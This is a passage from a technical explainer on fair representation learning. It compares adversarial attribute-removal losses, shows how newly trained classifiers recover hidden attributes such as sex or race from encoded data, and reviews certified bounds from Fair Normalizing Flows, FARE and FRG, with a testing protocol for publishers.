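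Kernel ridge regression avoids the problem without a special loss. Its best fit is never worse than predicting the mean of S for everyone, so J cannot exceed the variance of S. The encoder therefore gets no reward for going past that point.

### The maximum-entropy loss

The last two losses in the table are lowest when the discriminator is completely uncertain. The uniform target comes from *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015), which calls it domain confusion. Roy and Boddeti (2019) proposed maximising the discriminator's entropy in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*. The two losses behave differently far from their shared minimum. At q = 0.99 the entropy loss has almost no slope, so a discriminator that is too strong can stall the encoder, as with the likelihood loss.

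Entropy is especially useful for attributes with more than two values. In Roy and Boddeti's example, the discriminator gives three groups probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, and the person belongs to the first. The likelihood loss is the same as for three equal probabilities, even though the second group is unlikely under the unequal ones. Entropy differs between the two cases. The encoder's part of the loss also doesn't need anyone's true group, so it can be computed on records of people who never disclosed their race, but the discriminator still needs some records with true values.

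Roy and Boddeti conclude that, when the outcome is independent of the attribute, the ideal encoder makes the discriminator assign equal probability to every group. This is possible only if the groups are equally large. On Adult, a well-trained discriminator that receives a code with no information about sex gives everyone a 67.5% chance of being a man. An encoder trained to bring this to 50% may move records to where the current discriminator outputs 50%, without mixing the sexes in their true proportions. Giving both groups equal total weight in the discriminator's loss makes 50% the right target. Dahal and Kacker use such class weights in TabChange.

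Maximising entropy removes the reward for reversed answers, but the encoder can still move information into features the current discriminator doesn't use. The entropy and likelihood losses are identical against a fully trained discriminator, because its probabilities are then the true ones. Any advantage of entropy therefore comes from training before that point. Roy and Boddeti found in a small linear example that the likelihood loss made the networks circle around the solution, while the entropy loss let them converge.

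Their clearest result comes from photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. Both losses allowed 89% accuracy at identifying the person, but attackers recovered the direction of the light 40% of the time with the entropy loss and 57% with the likelihood loss. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the directions were equally common, so both losses left a good deal of information about the lighting.

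The results on tabular data are less informative. On Adult, attackers scored 65.5% with the entropy loss and 67.7% with the likelihood loss, but always guessing "man" would score higher than 65.5%. On German Credit, Roy and Boddeti report 86.3% accuracy at predicting credit, far above the other methods. The 2019 paper on SARL, which Boddeti co-wrote, lists 72.5% for the same system, so the 86.3% is probably a mistake.

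Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, adapted the idea to attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. Their "focal entropy" puts extra weight on making the discriminator confuse similar values, since very different ones are easy to separate. They report an attacker accuracy of 62% on Adult, the lowest of the eight methods they list, but this too is below the majority rate. For Adult, they counted every value of the attribute as similar, which reduces focal entropy to ordinary entropy.

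## Attacking the altered data with newly trained classifiers

Whatever loss the system uses, a publisher can test the altered table by training new classifiers to predict the protected attribute. The publisher freezes the autoencoder, runs records with known values of the attribute through it, trains the classifiers on part of the output, and measures how well they predict the attribute on the rest. The discriminator's final score can't replace this test because it describes one network at one moment of training, while a recipient can train any classifier for as long as they like.

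### A discriminator at 49% and an attacker at 56%

Elazar and Goldberg gave an early warning from work on text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They removed the emojis from tweets and trained an encoder and a predictor to tell from the words whether the emojis had been positive or negative. A discriminator, connected to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer, was trained to predict from the hidden code whether the author was Black or white. The race labels were estimates based on wording and location, so the words were unusually predictive of the labels. Each group wrote half the tweets, so chance accuracy was 50%.

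After 50 epochs the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same design on the same tweets, which reached 56.0%. They tested on 10,000 tweets, giving a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the difference isn't noise. In a second task, the predictor was trained to detect whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

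| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The discriminator's accuracy was near 50% in all four cases. Adversarial training removed some information, but for gender it removed less than a fifth of the attacker's advantage over chance.

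### Why training order matters

The discriminator had the same design as the attacker, so it could have represented any rule the attacker found. But the discriminator trained on a code that changed at every step, while the attacker trained on a fixed one.

A simplified case shows how a discriminator can stay near chance while the code keeps leaking. Suppose the code is a single number, and the only trace of race is a difference between the two groups' averages. The discriminator multiplies the number by a weight. Training pushes the weight in the direction of the difference, and gradient reversal pushes the difference in the opposite direction to the weight. With small steps of equal size, the two values go round in a circle:

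| Difference between the groups | Discriminator's weight | Discriminator's accuracy | New attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chance | Succeeds |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Above chance | Succeeds |
| 0 | 1 | Chance | Fails |
| −0.7 | 0.7 | Below chance | Succeeds |
| −1 | 0 | Chance | Succeeds |

The second half of the circle repeats the first with the signs reversed. The discriminator's accuracy averages 50%, but the code contains no information about race at only two moments in each cycle. A real code has many numbers, which are unlikely to all reach zero at the same time. The accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's discriminator fluctuated around 50% for most of training.

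They also tested whether the encoder had overfitted, removing the attribute from its training tweets but not from others. It had not. Classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets still predicted the attribute correctly for 58.1% to 64.3% of the remaining 10%. On a new set of 166,000 tweets, accuracy in predicting race in the emoji task reached 59.7%, so a test that reuses the development data can understate the leak. Rare words may explain part of the leak. Tweets that at least nine of ten classifiers got right contained rarer words, which the encoder had few chances to adjust during training. The equivalent in a table would be a rare category, such as private household service in the Adult data.

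Strengthening the discriminator helped only slightly, and sometimes it raised the attacker's accuracy. Five discriminators lowered that accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the model could not learn the main task. When race and emoji type were correlated in the training data, increasing the discriminator's hidden units from 300 to 5,000 raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to 69.4%.

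### Rescaling the hidden code

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, found similar failures in tabular data. They point out that a discriminator gives only a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(S; code) ≥ H(S) − discriminator's cross-entropy

On Adult, H(S) for sex is about 0.631. A discriminator that gives everyone a 67.5% chance of being a man has a cross-entropy of 0.631, so the lower limit on the mutual information is zero, however much information about sex the code contains. Adversarial training pushes this limit down, but the mutual information can stay well above it.

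Gupta and colleagues' most striking attack used the same kind of classifier as the discriminator. They tested it on codes from two adversarial systems. One was Roy and Boddeti's, which maximises the discriminator's entropy, and the other was Adversarial Forgetting, a 2020 system by Jaiswal and colleagues that uses a learned mask to suppress parts of the code. The classifier could not predict sex when trained directly on the codes, but it did so easily once they were standardised by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

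Standardising can make a small difference between groups easier to learn, although it adds no information. Suppose a column of the code is 0.500 for every man and 0.501 for every woman. A network would need a weight in the thousands to separate them clearly, and ordinary training may never produce one that large. After standardising, with the proportions of men and women in Adult, the values are −0.69 for men and 1.44 for women, which almost any classifier can use. During training, an encoder can therefore defeat the discriminator by shrinking the difference instead of removing it.

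Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. Gupta and colleagues added batch normalisation, a similar rescaling step, to the discriminator in Roy and Boddeti's system, and the hidden information remained.

They also trained five kinds of downstream model to predict income from the standardised codes. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system allows more accurate predictions at a given parity gap. The scores use the largest gap from five runs.

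| System | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Network, one hidden layer | Network, two hidden layers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | 0.235 | 0.264 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| Roy and Boddeti | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.025 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.327 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.303 |

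All three adversarial systems scored worst with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Some of Madras and colleagues' codes gave small parity gaps with logistic regression but not with forests or neural networks, so a publisher who tested only logistic regression would have approved them. Results for Gupta and colleagues' own system, which limits mutual information without a discriminator, varied much less between classifiers.

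The second dataset, Heritage Health, describes about 51,000 patients. The protected attribute is age, divided into nine bands. Adversarial Forgetting again did far worse with a random forest (0.067) than with logistic regression (0.173). Roy and Boddeti's system scored between 0 and 0.015 with every model.

### Three encoders under a different attack

In *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev repeated these attacks on Adult and published the accuracies. They attacked Madras and colleagues' system, whose discriminator had one hidden layer of eight units, with a network that had three layers of 200 units. Simple preprocessing was enough for the attacks on the other two systems.

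| System | Accuracy on income | Attacker of the discriminator's type | Different attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% |
| Roy and Boddeti | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% |
| Madras and colleagues | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | Not applicable | 59.56% |

These figures probably weight the two sexes equally, since otherwise always guessing "man" would beat both 50.00% and 59.56%. If so, 85.18% corresponds to a BER of 0.148, about the same as for unaltered Adult records. If the figures are ordinary accuracies, 85.18% is still close to the 85.0% that Sadeghi and colleagues list for the original data. Either way, Roy and Boddeti's code had apparently hidden almost nothing, although the first attacker scored exactly at chance.

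Balunović and colleagues tested each of the three adversarial systems at only one setting, and all three predicted income about as well as a model without fairness training. A higher weight on the discriminator might have removed more information about the protected attribute. Still, the result shows that the first attacker's score was a poor measure of leakage.

The result of adversarial training also depends on its random starting point. In a synthetic test, one group had clusters at the top left and top right, and the other had clusters at the bottom left and bottom right. The outcome was 1 in the top right and bottom left. Reversing the signs of the second group's coordinates hides the group perfectly, because both groups then occupy the same two places, and it still separates the outcomes perfectly. Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training from 100 random starting points, and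 it rarely found a representation that hid the group.

### People with the same outcome

Newly trained attackers that can't predict the protected attribute across the whole population may still predict it among people with the same outcome. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report that most well-known methods failed to remove demographic information accurately, so they used the encoder from Fair Normalizing Flows for their main tests. They used logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks as attackers, and repeated the training with three seeds.

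They measured leakage by the AUC, the probability that an attacker gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They had removed half the records with positive outcomes from the group that had fewer of them, which in the Adult dataset meant removing half of the high-earning women.

| Dataset | Everyone, ordinary code | Everyone, after removal | Same outcome, ordinary code | Same outcome, after removal |
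|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the last three datasets, hiding the attribute across the whole population made it easier to recover among people with the same outcome. To see how, suppose 31 of 100 men and 11 of 100 women are high earners, and the code marks 21 people of each sex as likely high earners. All 21 marked men are high earners, while the marked women include all 11 high earners and 10 low earners. No one can infer sex from the mark alone, but anyone who also knows people's incomes can tell that every marked low earner is a woman and every unmarked high earner is a man.

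This matters to a publisher who includes the true outcome in the altered table, as in the second use of GANSan. Parikh and colleagues also trained encoders to hide sex separately within each outcome. On Adult, this lowered the AUC within outcomes to 0.55, while the AUC for everyone together was 0.62.

### Mouse ages and encoded records

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. They updated the discriminator five times for every two adversarial updates to the encoder. The discriminator's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes during training, but afterwards even logistic regression recovered considerable information about the attributes from the code.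 The balanced accuracy of the logistic regression mostly fell as they raised the weight on the adversarial loss.

Paul and colleagues suggest that a discriminator of limited capacity can leave information behind. That is an unlikely explanation here, because their discriminator had several layers and logistic regression can learn only linear rules. The way they chose the final network may have contributed, because in the cross-validation runs they kept the state with the lowest error on age, regardless of how much information it leaked.

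*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) reports more favourable results for VEIL, a commercial system that compresses records into codes for a chosen prediction task. Samuelson is an executive at the company behind VEIL. The system has no discriminator for a protected attribute, so the results provide little evidence about adversarial removal, but they illustrate how to interpret such tests. Samuelson compared each attacker's accuracy with that of a guess made without the code.

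| Tabular dataset | Attacker's advantage, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Song features | +9.39 | 0.063 |
| Ames house prices | −1.06 | 0.938 |
| Home Credit loans | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| Credit card default | −0.15 | 0.999 |

None of these advantages is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the codes are safe. For the songs, the attribute was whether one feature was above its median, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a possible parity gap of 0.19. On thousands of records, this advantage would be overwhelming evidence of a leak. Since the p-value was 0.063, the test probably used fewer than about a hundred records, or the attack was very unstable.

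An advantage of exactly zero on Home Credit probably means the attacker always guessed the majority value. The BER or AUC could show whether the attacker's scores still separated the groups. On two image datasets, the attackers' advantages were 35 and 40 points, so the same system can leak a lot about an attribute that is closely related to the prediction task.

### A test protocol

*PASS* (2025) notes that adversarial methods share a vulnerability to stronger or unseen attackers, and reports results for both the discriminator and a new attacker. Anyone publishing altered data should report at least both. Most of the attacks above targeted hidden codes, but the same procedure works on an altered table, as it did when GANSan was tested with three outside classifiers.

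| Part of the test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Attack records that played no part in training the autoencoder, and keep all of one person's rows on the same side of the split | The autoencoder disguises only its training records, or the attacker merely recognises individuals |
| Run the same attackers on the original table | The attackers are too weak to find even a known leak |
| Shuffle the protected attribute and train the attackers again | A score above chance comes from the sample or a mistake in the test |
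| Use logistic regression, boosted trees, and small and large neural networks | The discriminator missed a pattern that another model can find |
| Attack the columns both as published and after standardising | The autoencoder has shrunk a trace without removing it |
| Report the BER or AUC | A large majority group conceals the leak |
| Repeat with several random seeds | One attacker trained badly, or one autoencoder was unusually good |
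| Give confidence intervals | A small sample makes a leaky table look safe |
| Give the attacker outside data, including true outcomes | The table reveals the attribute only in combination with other facts |

A poor cut-off can raise the BER enough to hide a leak, so the tester should choose the cut-off on validation records or give both groups equal weight in training. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a BER of about 0.44, and an AUC of 0.85 to a BER of about 0.23.

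Retraining the autoencoder with different random seeds shows whether the method is reliable. But the publisher releases only one table, so the tester should also attack that table with classifiers trained from several seeds. The strongest attack matters more than the average. Because the best of many classifiers may just have been lucky, the tester should choose it using validation records and then measure it once on untouched test records.

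The confidence interval for the BER should reflect the size of both groups. With 15,000 Adult test records, the 95% margin of error for a BER near 0.5 is about 0.009. With 100 German Credit applicants, 19 of them young, it is about 0.12, so a measured BER of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of 0.38 and a parity gap of 0.24. A publisher who claims that leakage is low should report the lower end of the interval. The interval applies only to the attacker tested, and a better attacker could achieve a lower BER.

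When an attacker has outside data, the tester needs to separate what the table reveals from what the attacker could already infer. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic data, similarly distinguishes a privacy leak from ordinary imputation, which fills in a missing value from general patterns. It uses a separate set of records as a control. In attribute removal, general patterns are part of the leak, so a better control is an attacker who has the outside data but not the table. If the imaginary firm publishes only working hours, the control is an attacker who knows only each person's site. That attacker does no better than chance, so the whole gain from adding the table counts as leakage.

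An attacker also needs some records with known values of the protected attribute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on synthetic tables, describes attackers who train on the released table and predict withheld attributes of real people. It names two toolkits for auditing tables against such attacks, TAPAS and Anonymeter. An altered table omits the protected column, so an attacker must get the labels elsewhere and match them to its rows. Samuelson lists identifiers, timestamps and row order among the possible links. If a publisher releases the altered rows in the same order as an earlier file that included sex, an attacker can recover each person's sex by matching rows, without a classifier.

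## Guarantees that hold against every attacker

Someone may later build a better classifier than any the tester trained. A guarantee therefore has to cover the best possible attacker, whose success depends only on how much the altered records of the two groups differ.

### The total variation bound

Let p₀(t) and p₁(t) be the shares of the two groups whose altered record is t. The total variation distance between the groups is

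Δ = ½ × Σ |p₀(t) − p₁(t)|

where the sum runs over every possible record. Δ is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution and 1 when they have no records in common.

The best attacker guesses, for each record, the group in which that record is more common. Its balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus its BER, is

½ × Σ max{p₀(t), p₁(t)} = (1 + Δ)/2

The equality holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and each group's shares add up to 1. In the earlier two-cell example, cell A contains 80% of the minority and 13.3% of the majority, so Δ is 0.667 and the best balanced accuracy is 83.3%, which matches the BER of 0.167.

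Δ also limits the parity gap of any downstream model that uses only the altered table, because every yes-or-no decision can be treated as a guess about group membership. If Δ is 0.1, no attacker's balanced accuracy exceeds 55% and no such model has a parity gap above 0.1. This bound covers every classifier, unlike Edwards and Storkey's lemma, which covered a limited class.

The equation Δ = 1 − 2 × BER is true only for the lowest BER that any attacker could reach. For an attacker that someone has actually trained, the relation is

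Δ ≥ 1 − 2 × BER

Attacks therefore supply only lower limits on Δ, and the publisher needs an upper one.

Even a small Δ can expose individuals. If Δ is 0.1, a tenth of the women could have altered records that no man has.

Counting records doesn't solve the problem either, because in a table with many columns almost every row is unique and so occurs in only one group. The estimate of Δ from such a sample would be close to 1 even if the two groups had identical distributions.

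### Fair Normalizing Flows

One way round this is to calculate the distribution of the output instead of counting. With an ordinary encoder that is infeasible, because many records can share a code and someone would have to find them all. Balunović and colleagues use normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, so each code comes from exactly one record in each group. They train one flow for each group. The density of a code is then

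density of the original record ÷ how much the flow stretches the space around it

For example, a flow that doubles every value in a column spreads the values twice as widely and halves their density.

Knowing both densities gives the best attacker directly, since it always chooses the group with the higher density. To estimate Δ, Balunović and colleagues apply this attacker to n codes from each group. The error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

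n ≥ −2 × ln((1 − √(1 − δ))/2) / ε²

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about 87,400 codes per group. A model of the original data can generate enough records, so this doesn't require data from that many real people.

The flows are trained to minimise a weighted sum of a prediction loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the groups' codes, taken in both directions. KL divergence also measures how far apart distributions are, and when it is small, Δ must be small too. It is used in place of Δ because Δ depends on yes-or-no guesses, which makes it unsuitable for gradient training.

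For categorical columns, the method needs no flow. It ranks the possible records by how common they are in each group and gives records of equal rank the same code. Suppose 50% of men are drivers, 30% managers and 20% clerks, while 50% of women are clerks, 30% managers and 20% drivers. Matching female clerks with male drivers, and female drivers with male clerks, reduces Δ from 0.3 to 0. But the same code now means "driver" for a man and "clerk" for a woman. To keep the codes useful for prediction, a second version matches only records with the same predicted outcome, and the system chooses between the two versions at random for each record.

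The weak point of the guarantee is that the owner of a real table has to estimate the density of the original records. The true Δ can exceed the calculated one by up to the sum of the two estimates' total variation errors. If each estimate is off by 0.05, a calculated Δ of 0.1 guarantees only that the true Δ is at most 0.2. Balunović and colleagues concede that these errors are often impossible to compute. They kept seven columns of the Adult dataset, two of which record education, but these still allow more than 300,000 combinations. There are only 24,129 training records, so the model has to infer the probability of most combinations from no examples of them.

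On Adult, the calculated limit on balanced accuracy was 61.12%, slightly above the 59.56% the attacker achieved in the earlier comparison. Income predictions were about as accurate as an ordinary network's on the same columns. The limit corresponds to a Δ of 0.22, but ordinary income models on unaltered Adult records have parity gaps of only 0.17 to 0.19. The guarantee therefore limits how much an analyst can deliberately discriminate, but it does not ensure that an ordinary income model will become any fairer.

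The Communities and Crime data show how much a lower limit can reduce accuracy. The task was to predict whether a community's violent crime rate was above the median, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Calculated Δ | Limit on attackers' balanced accuracy | Accuracy in predicting crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.53 | 76.5% | 83% |
| 0.23 | 61.5% | 69% |

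Some of this loss is unavoidable, because 71% of the communities in one racial group had a particular crime label, compared with only 18% in the other.

Balunović and colleagues also tested the method on COMPAS, law school admissions and the Heritage Health records. On the health records, the parity gap between older and younger patients fell from 0.39 to 0.08, and accuracy fell by 3.9%. That drop doesn't include the accuracy lost earlier, when they removed half the columns to make the density easier to estimate. Removing those columns lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1%.

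*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) lists three more drawbacks of the flows. They need every new person's protected attribute, they require a separate model for each group, and their codes must have as many dimensions as the record. The paper's alternative avoids all three by training one encoder to give every group's codes the same normal distribution. On Adult, two versions kept 85.0% accuracy on income, and large neural networks identified sex with 56.6% and 57.5% accuracy. These attackers were less accurate than those tested on Fair Normalizing Flows, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only attackers that use logistic regression.

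### Limiting mutual information

Mutual information also limits Δ, and with it every parity gap. If π is the share of people in one group,

I(S; T) ≥ 2π(1 − π) × Δ²

To derive the formula, we write I(S; T) as the average KL divergence of each group's distribution from the overall one, weighted by group size. The larger group's total variation distance from the overall distribution is πΔ and the smaller group's is (1 − π)Δ, where π is the smaller group's share. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least twice the square of the corresponding distance. Adding the two weighted terms gives the formula.

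Gupta and colleagues proved a more elaborate version, but their published bound is about twice as large as necessary because their proof limits the parity gap to 2Δ, when the gap can't exceed Δ. In the two-cell example, where π is 0.1 and the mutual information is 0.097, the formula above limits Δ to 0.73, fairly close to its true value of 0.67, while the published version allows a gap of 1, the largest possible.

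Because Δ is squared, the mutual information has to be very small. For sex on Adult, guaranteeing a parity gap of at most 0.1 requires mutual information of at most 0.0044, which is 0.7% of the initial uncertainty about sex.

Gupta and colleagues limit the mutual information by splitting it in two:

I(S; code) = I(record; code) − I(record; code | S)

The first term is all the information the code contains about a person's record. The second is the information the code adds about the record for someone who already knows the person's group. Subtracting the second from the first gives the information the code contains about the group, so an upper limit on that information requires an upper limit on the first term and a lower limit on the second.

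The encoder turns each record into a normal distribution and samples the code from it. The average KL divergence between these distributions and one fixed normal distribution is an upper limit on the first term. Contrastive estimation gives a lower limit on the second term. A network receives a person's record and several codes, one from that person and the rest from other people in the same group, and learns to score how well each code fits the record. The more reliably it picks out the right code, the more information the codes must contain about records within the group.

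Training thus reduces an upper estimate of leakage, whereas adversarial training reduces a lower estimate. The predictor also receives S during training, so including a person's sex in the code does not help predict income.

On the earlier scale that combines accuracy with the parity gap, this system scored 0.307 on Adult. MIFR, which is partly adversarial, scored 0.251, and CVIB, which relies on reconstructing the records, scored 0.182. On the Heritage Health records, with age as the protected attribute, the scores were 0.319, 0.202 and 0.191, in the same order. These scores come from measured gaps. The theorem would turn a known mutual information into a guaranteed limit, but training only estimates the information from samples, with no allowance for error. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) therefore conclude that the method gives no strict certificate, meaning no upper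 limit that holds with a stated probability for the data someone has.

### FARE: so few records that one can count them

FARE makes counting possible by allowing only a small number of different outputs. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same typical record, with the median of each numerical column and the commonest value of each categorical one. When it splits a cell in two, the tree minimises

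(1 − γ) × Gini(outcome) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(S))

averaged over the two parts by size. Gini is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with one of the two values. It is 0 when everyone in a cell is alike and 0.5 when the cell is evenly divided. The tree therefore looks for cells whose members have the same outcome but are evenly divided between the groups, and γ sets the balance between the two aims.

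With k cells, the best attacker only has to choose a group for each cell. To limit this attacker's balanced accuracy, Jovanović and colleagues allow for three kinds of sampling error:

1. From the training records, they calculate the lowest plausible share of each group in the population.
2. From records that played no part in building the tree, they calculate the highest plausible share of each group within each cell.
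3. From the test records, they estimate how many people fall into each cell and add a margin for error.

The chances of error in the three steps are 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the final limit holds with 95% confidence. Doubling that limit and subtracting 1 gives the certificate, a limit on the parity gap of any model. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data or the kind of model.

This caution pushes the certificate above the true Δ, especially when one group is small. If the two-cell table were FARE's output and each step used 10,000 records, the certificate would be about 0.86, although the true Δ is 0.67. Most of the difference arises because the calculation divides the attacker's success on the minority by the minority's share, which may be lower than it appears.

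The following results are for predicting income in California, with sex as the protected attribute and 165,546 training records. Always guessing the more common income class would be right 64% of the time.

| Emphasis | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| Balanced | 8 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.113 |
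| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

Between the last two balanced settings, adding 42 cells raised accuracy by half a percentage point and the certificate by 0.078. Each extra cell gives an attacker another distinction to use and leaves fewer records to measure it with.

On the Heritage Health records, with patients divided at age 60, one version kept 79.3% accuracy, with a measured gap of 0.262 and a certified upper bound of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 models on its output, half of them to predict age. Several had larger gaps than the first model, but no gap exceeded the bound.

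A measured gap and a certificate differ most when an analyst has a new task. For one medical condition that the tree had not been trained to predict, a model's measured gap between age groups was below 0.05, but the certificate was 0.57, so another model using the same table might have treated the groups very differently.

FARE is also fast. It took three seconds on the California data, compared with 19 minutes for Fair Normalizing Flows and 57 minutes for Gupta and colleagues' system.

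### FRG: choosing the limit first

FARE's users discover the certificate only after building the tree. FRG, the system described in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (October 2025), starts from a limit ε on the parity gap and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. It works in three stages:

1. It trains an encoder and decoder to preserve the records, subject to a penalty whenever the predicted upper limit on the gap exceeds ε. A discriminator takes one to ten training steps for each candidate encoder.
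2. It freezes the encoder and trains a new attacker on the resulting codes.
3. It applies the attacker to held-out records. These form pairs with one person from each group, and the differences between the attacker's guesses give a confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

FRG tests only one encoder, because repeatedly testing new encoders on the same records would eventually produce a pass by luck. The same problem arises if someone builds a hundred FARE trees and publishes the one with the lowest certificate, because the 95% confidence applies to a tree chosen in advance.

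FRG was tested on Adult and Heritage Health with sex as the protected attribute, and on California incomes with marital status. Each experiment set δ to 0.1 and was repeated with 20 training sets. At least 90% of the runs stayed within the limit, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult, and at least 90% returned an encoder. Among the methods that reliably met the limit, FRG tended to give the best predictions. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the promised probability, because even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

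A strict limit also requires many held-out records. FRG's test on Adult used about 2,700 people, about 880 of them women. If each woman appears in one pair and the attacker guesses "man" and "woman" equally often, the margin of error is about 0.04. An encoder would then pass at ε = 0.04 only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero.

The more serious problem is that FRG's proof requires the best possible attacker, but the program trains an ordinary network and treats it as the best. If that network finds a gap of 0.05 where a better attacker would find 0.2, the encoder can pass at ε = 0.1 almost every time, and more held-out records would only make this wrong result more likely. On Adult, the network might even guess "man" for everyone, which gives a gap of zero. FRG's designers show that maximising the covariance between the guess and S is equivalent to maximising the gap. Training the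 attacker this way would not reward guessing the majority for everyone, but in practice they trained it to predict S.

FRG's designers criticise FARE's certificates as loose, often several times the limit a user wanted. Part of that extra margin is needed because FARE's guarantee also covers attackers that nobody has trained. FRG's confidence interval covers sampling error for one attacker, but not the chance that a better one exists. FRG's designers considered bounds that don't require an attacker, but found them too loose to preserve useful information.

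### Readable tables and later populations

Fair Normalizing Flows, FRG and the system by Gupta and colleagues all output codes. A decoder that receives only the code could produce a table from it without weakening the guarantee, but the table would lack any details that depend on the protected attribute.

A flow can convert a code back to the exact original record, but only if the analyst knows the person's group. Otherwise, each code gives two possible records. Balunović and colleagues used this conversion to calculate how many more points rejected law school applicants would have needed on the entrance test to be admitted. On average, non-white applicants needed 4.2 more points and white applicants needed 7.7 more.

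FARE's output has the original columns but at most k different rows, where k is the number of cells. With eight cells, a table of 165,546 people has at most eight different rows. An analyst could work out which people are in each cell but couldn't study differences among people in the same cell.

These guarantees cover only the output, not the output combined with other data. For example, adding people's true incomes to a perfectly protected version of the Adult data would raise Δ to at least 0.199.

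The guarantees also apply only to the population from which the records came. In a small FARE tree for the whole United States, one of six cells contained people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women were in this cell when the owner counted them. If the figure for women later rose to 40%, a model that accepted only people in this cell would have a parity gap of 0.1, even if the original certificate had limited the gap to 0.03.

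Jovanović and colleagues built a tree from Californian records for 2015 and tested it on records for 2016, where the results were somewhat worse. FRG's guarantee would still hold if the relationship between records and outcomes changed, since it doesn't involve outcomes, but its designers leave changes in the records themselves to future work. An owner who wants a valid limit for a new population has to collect new records from it, including the protected attribute, and recalculate the limit.
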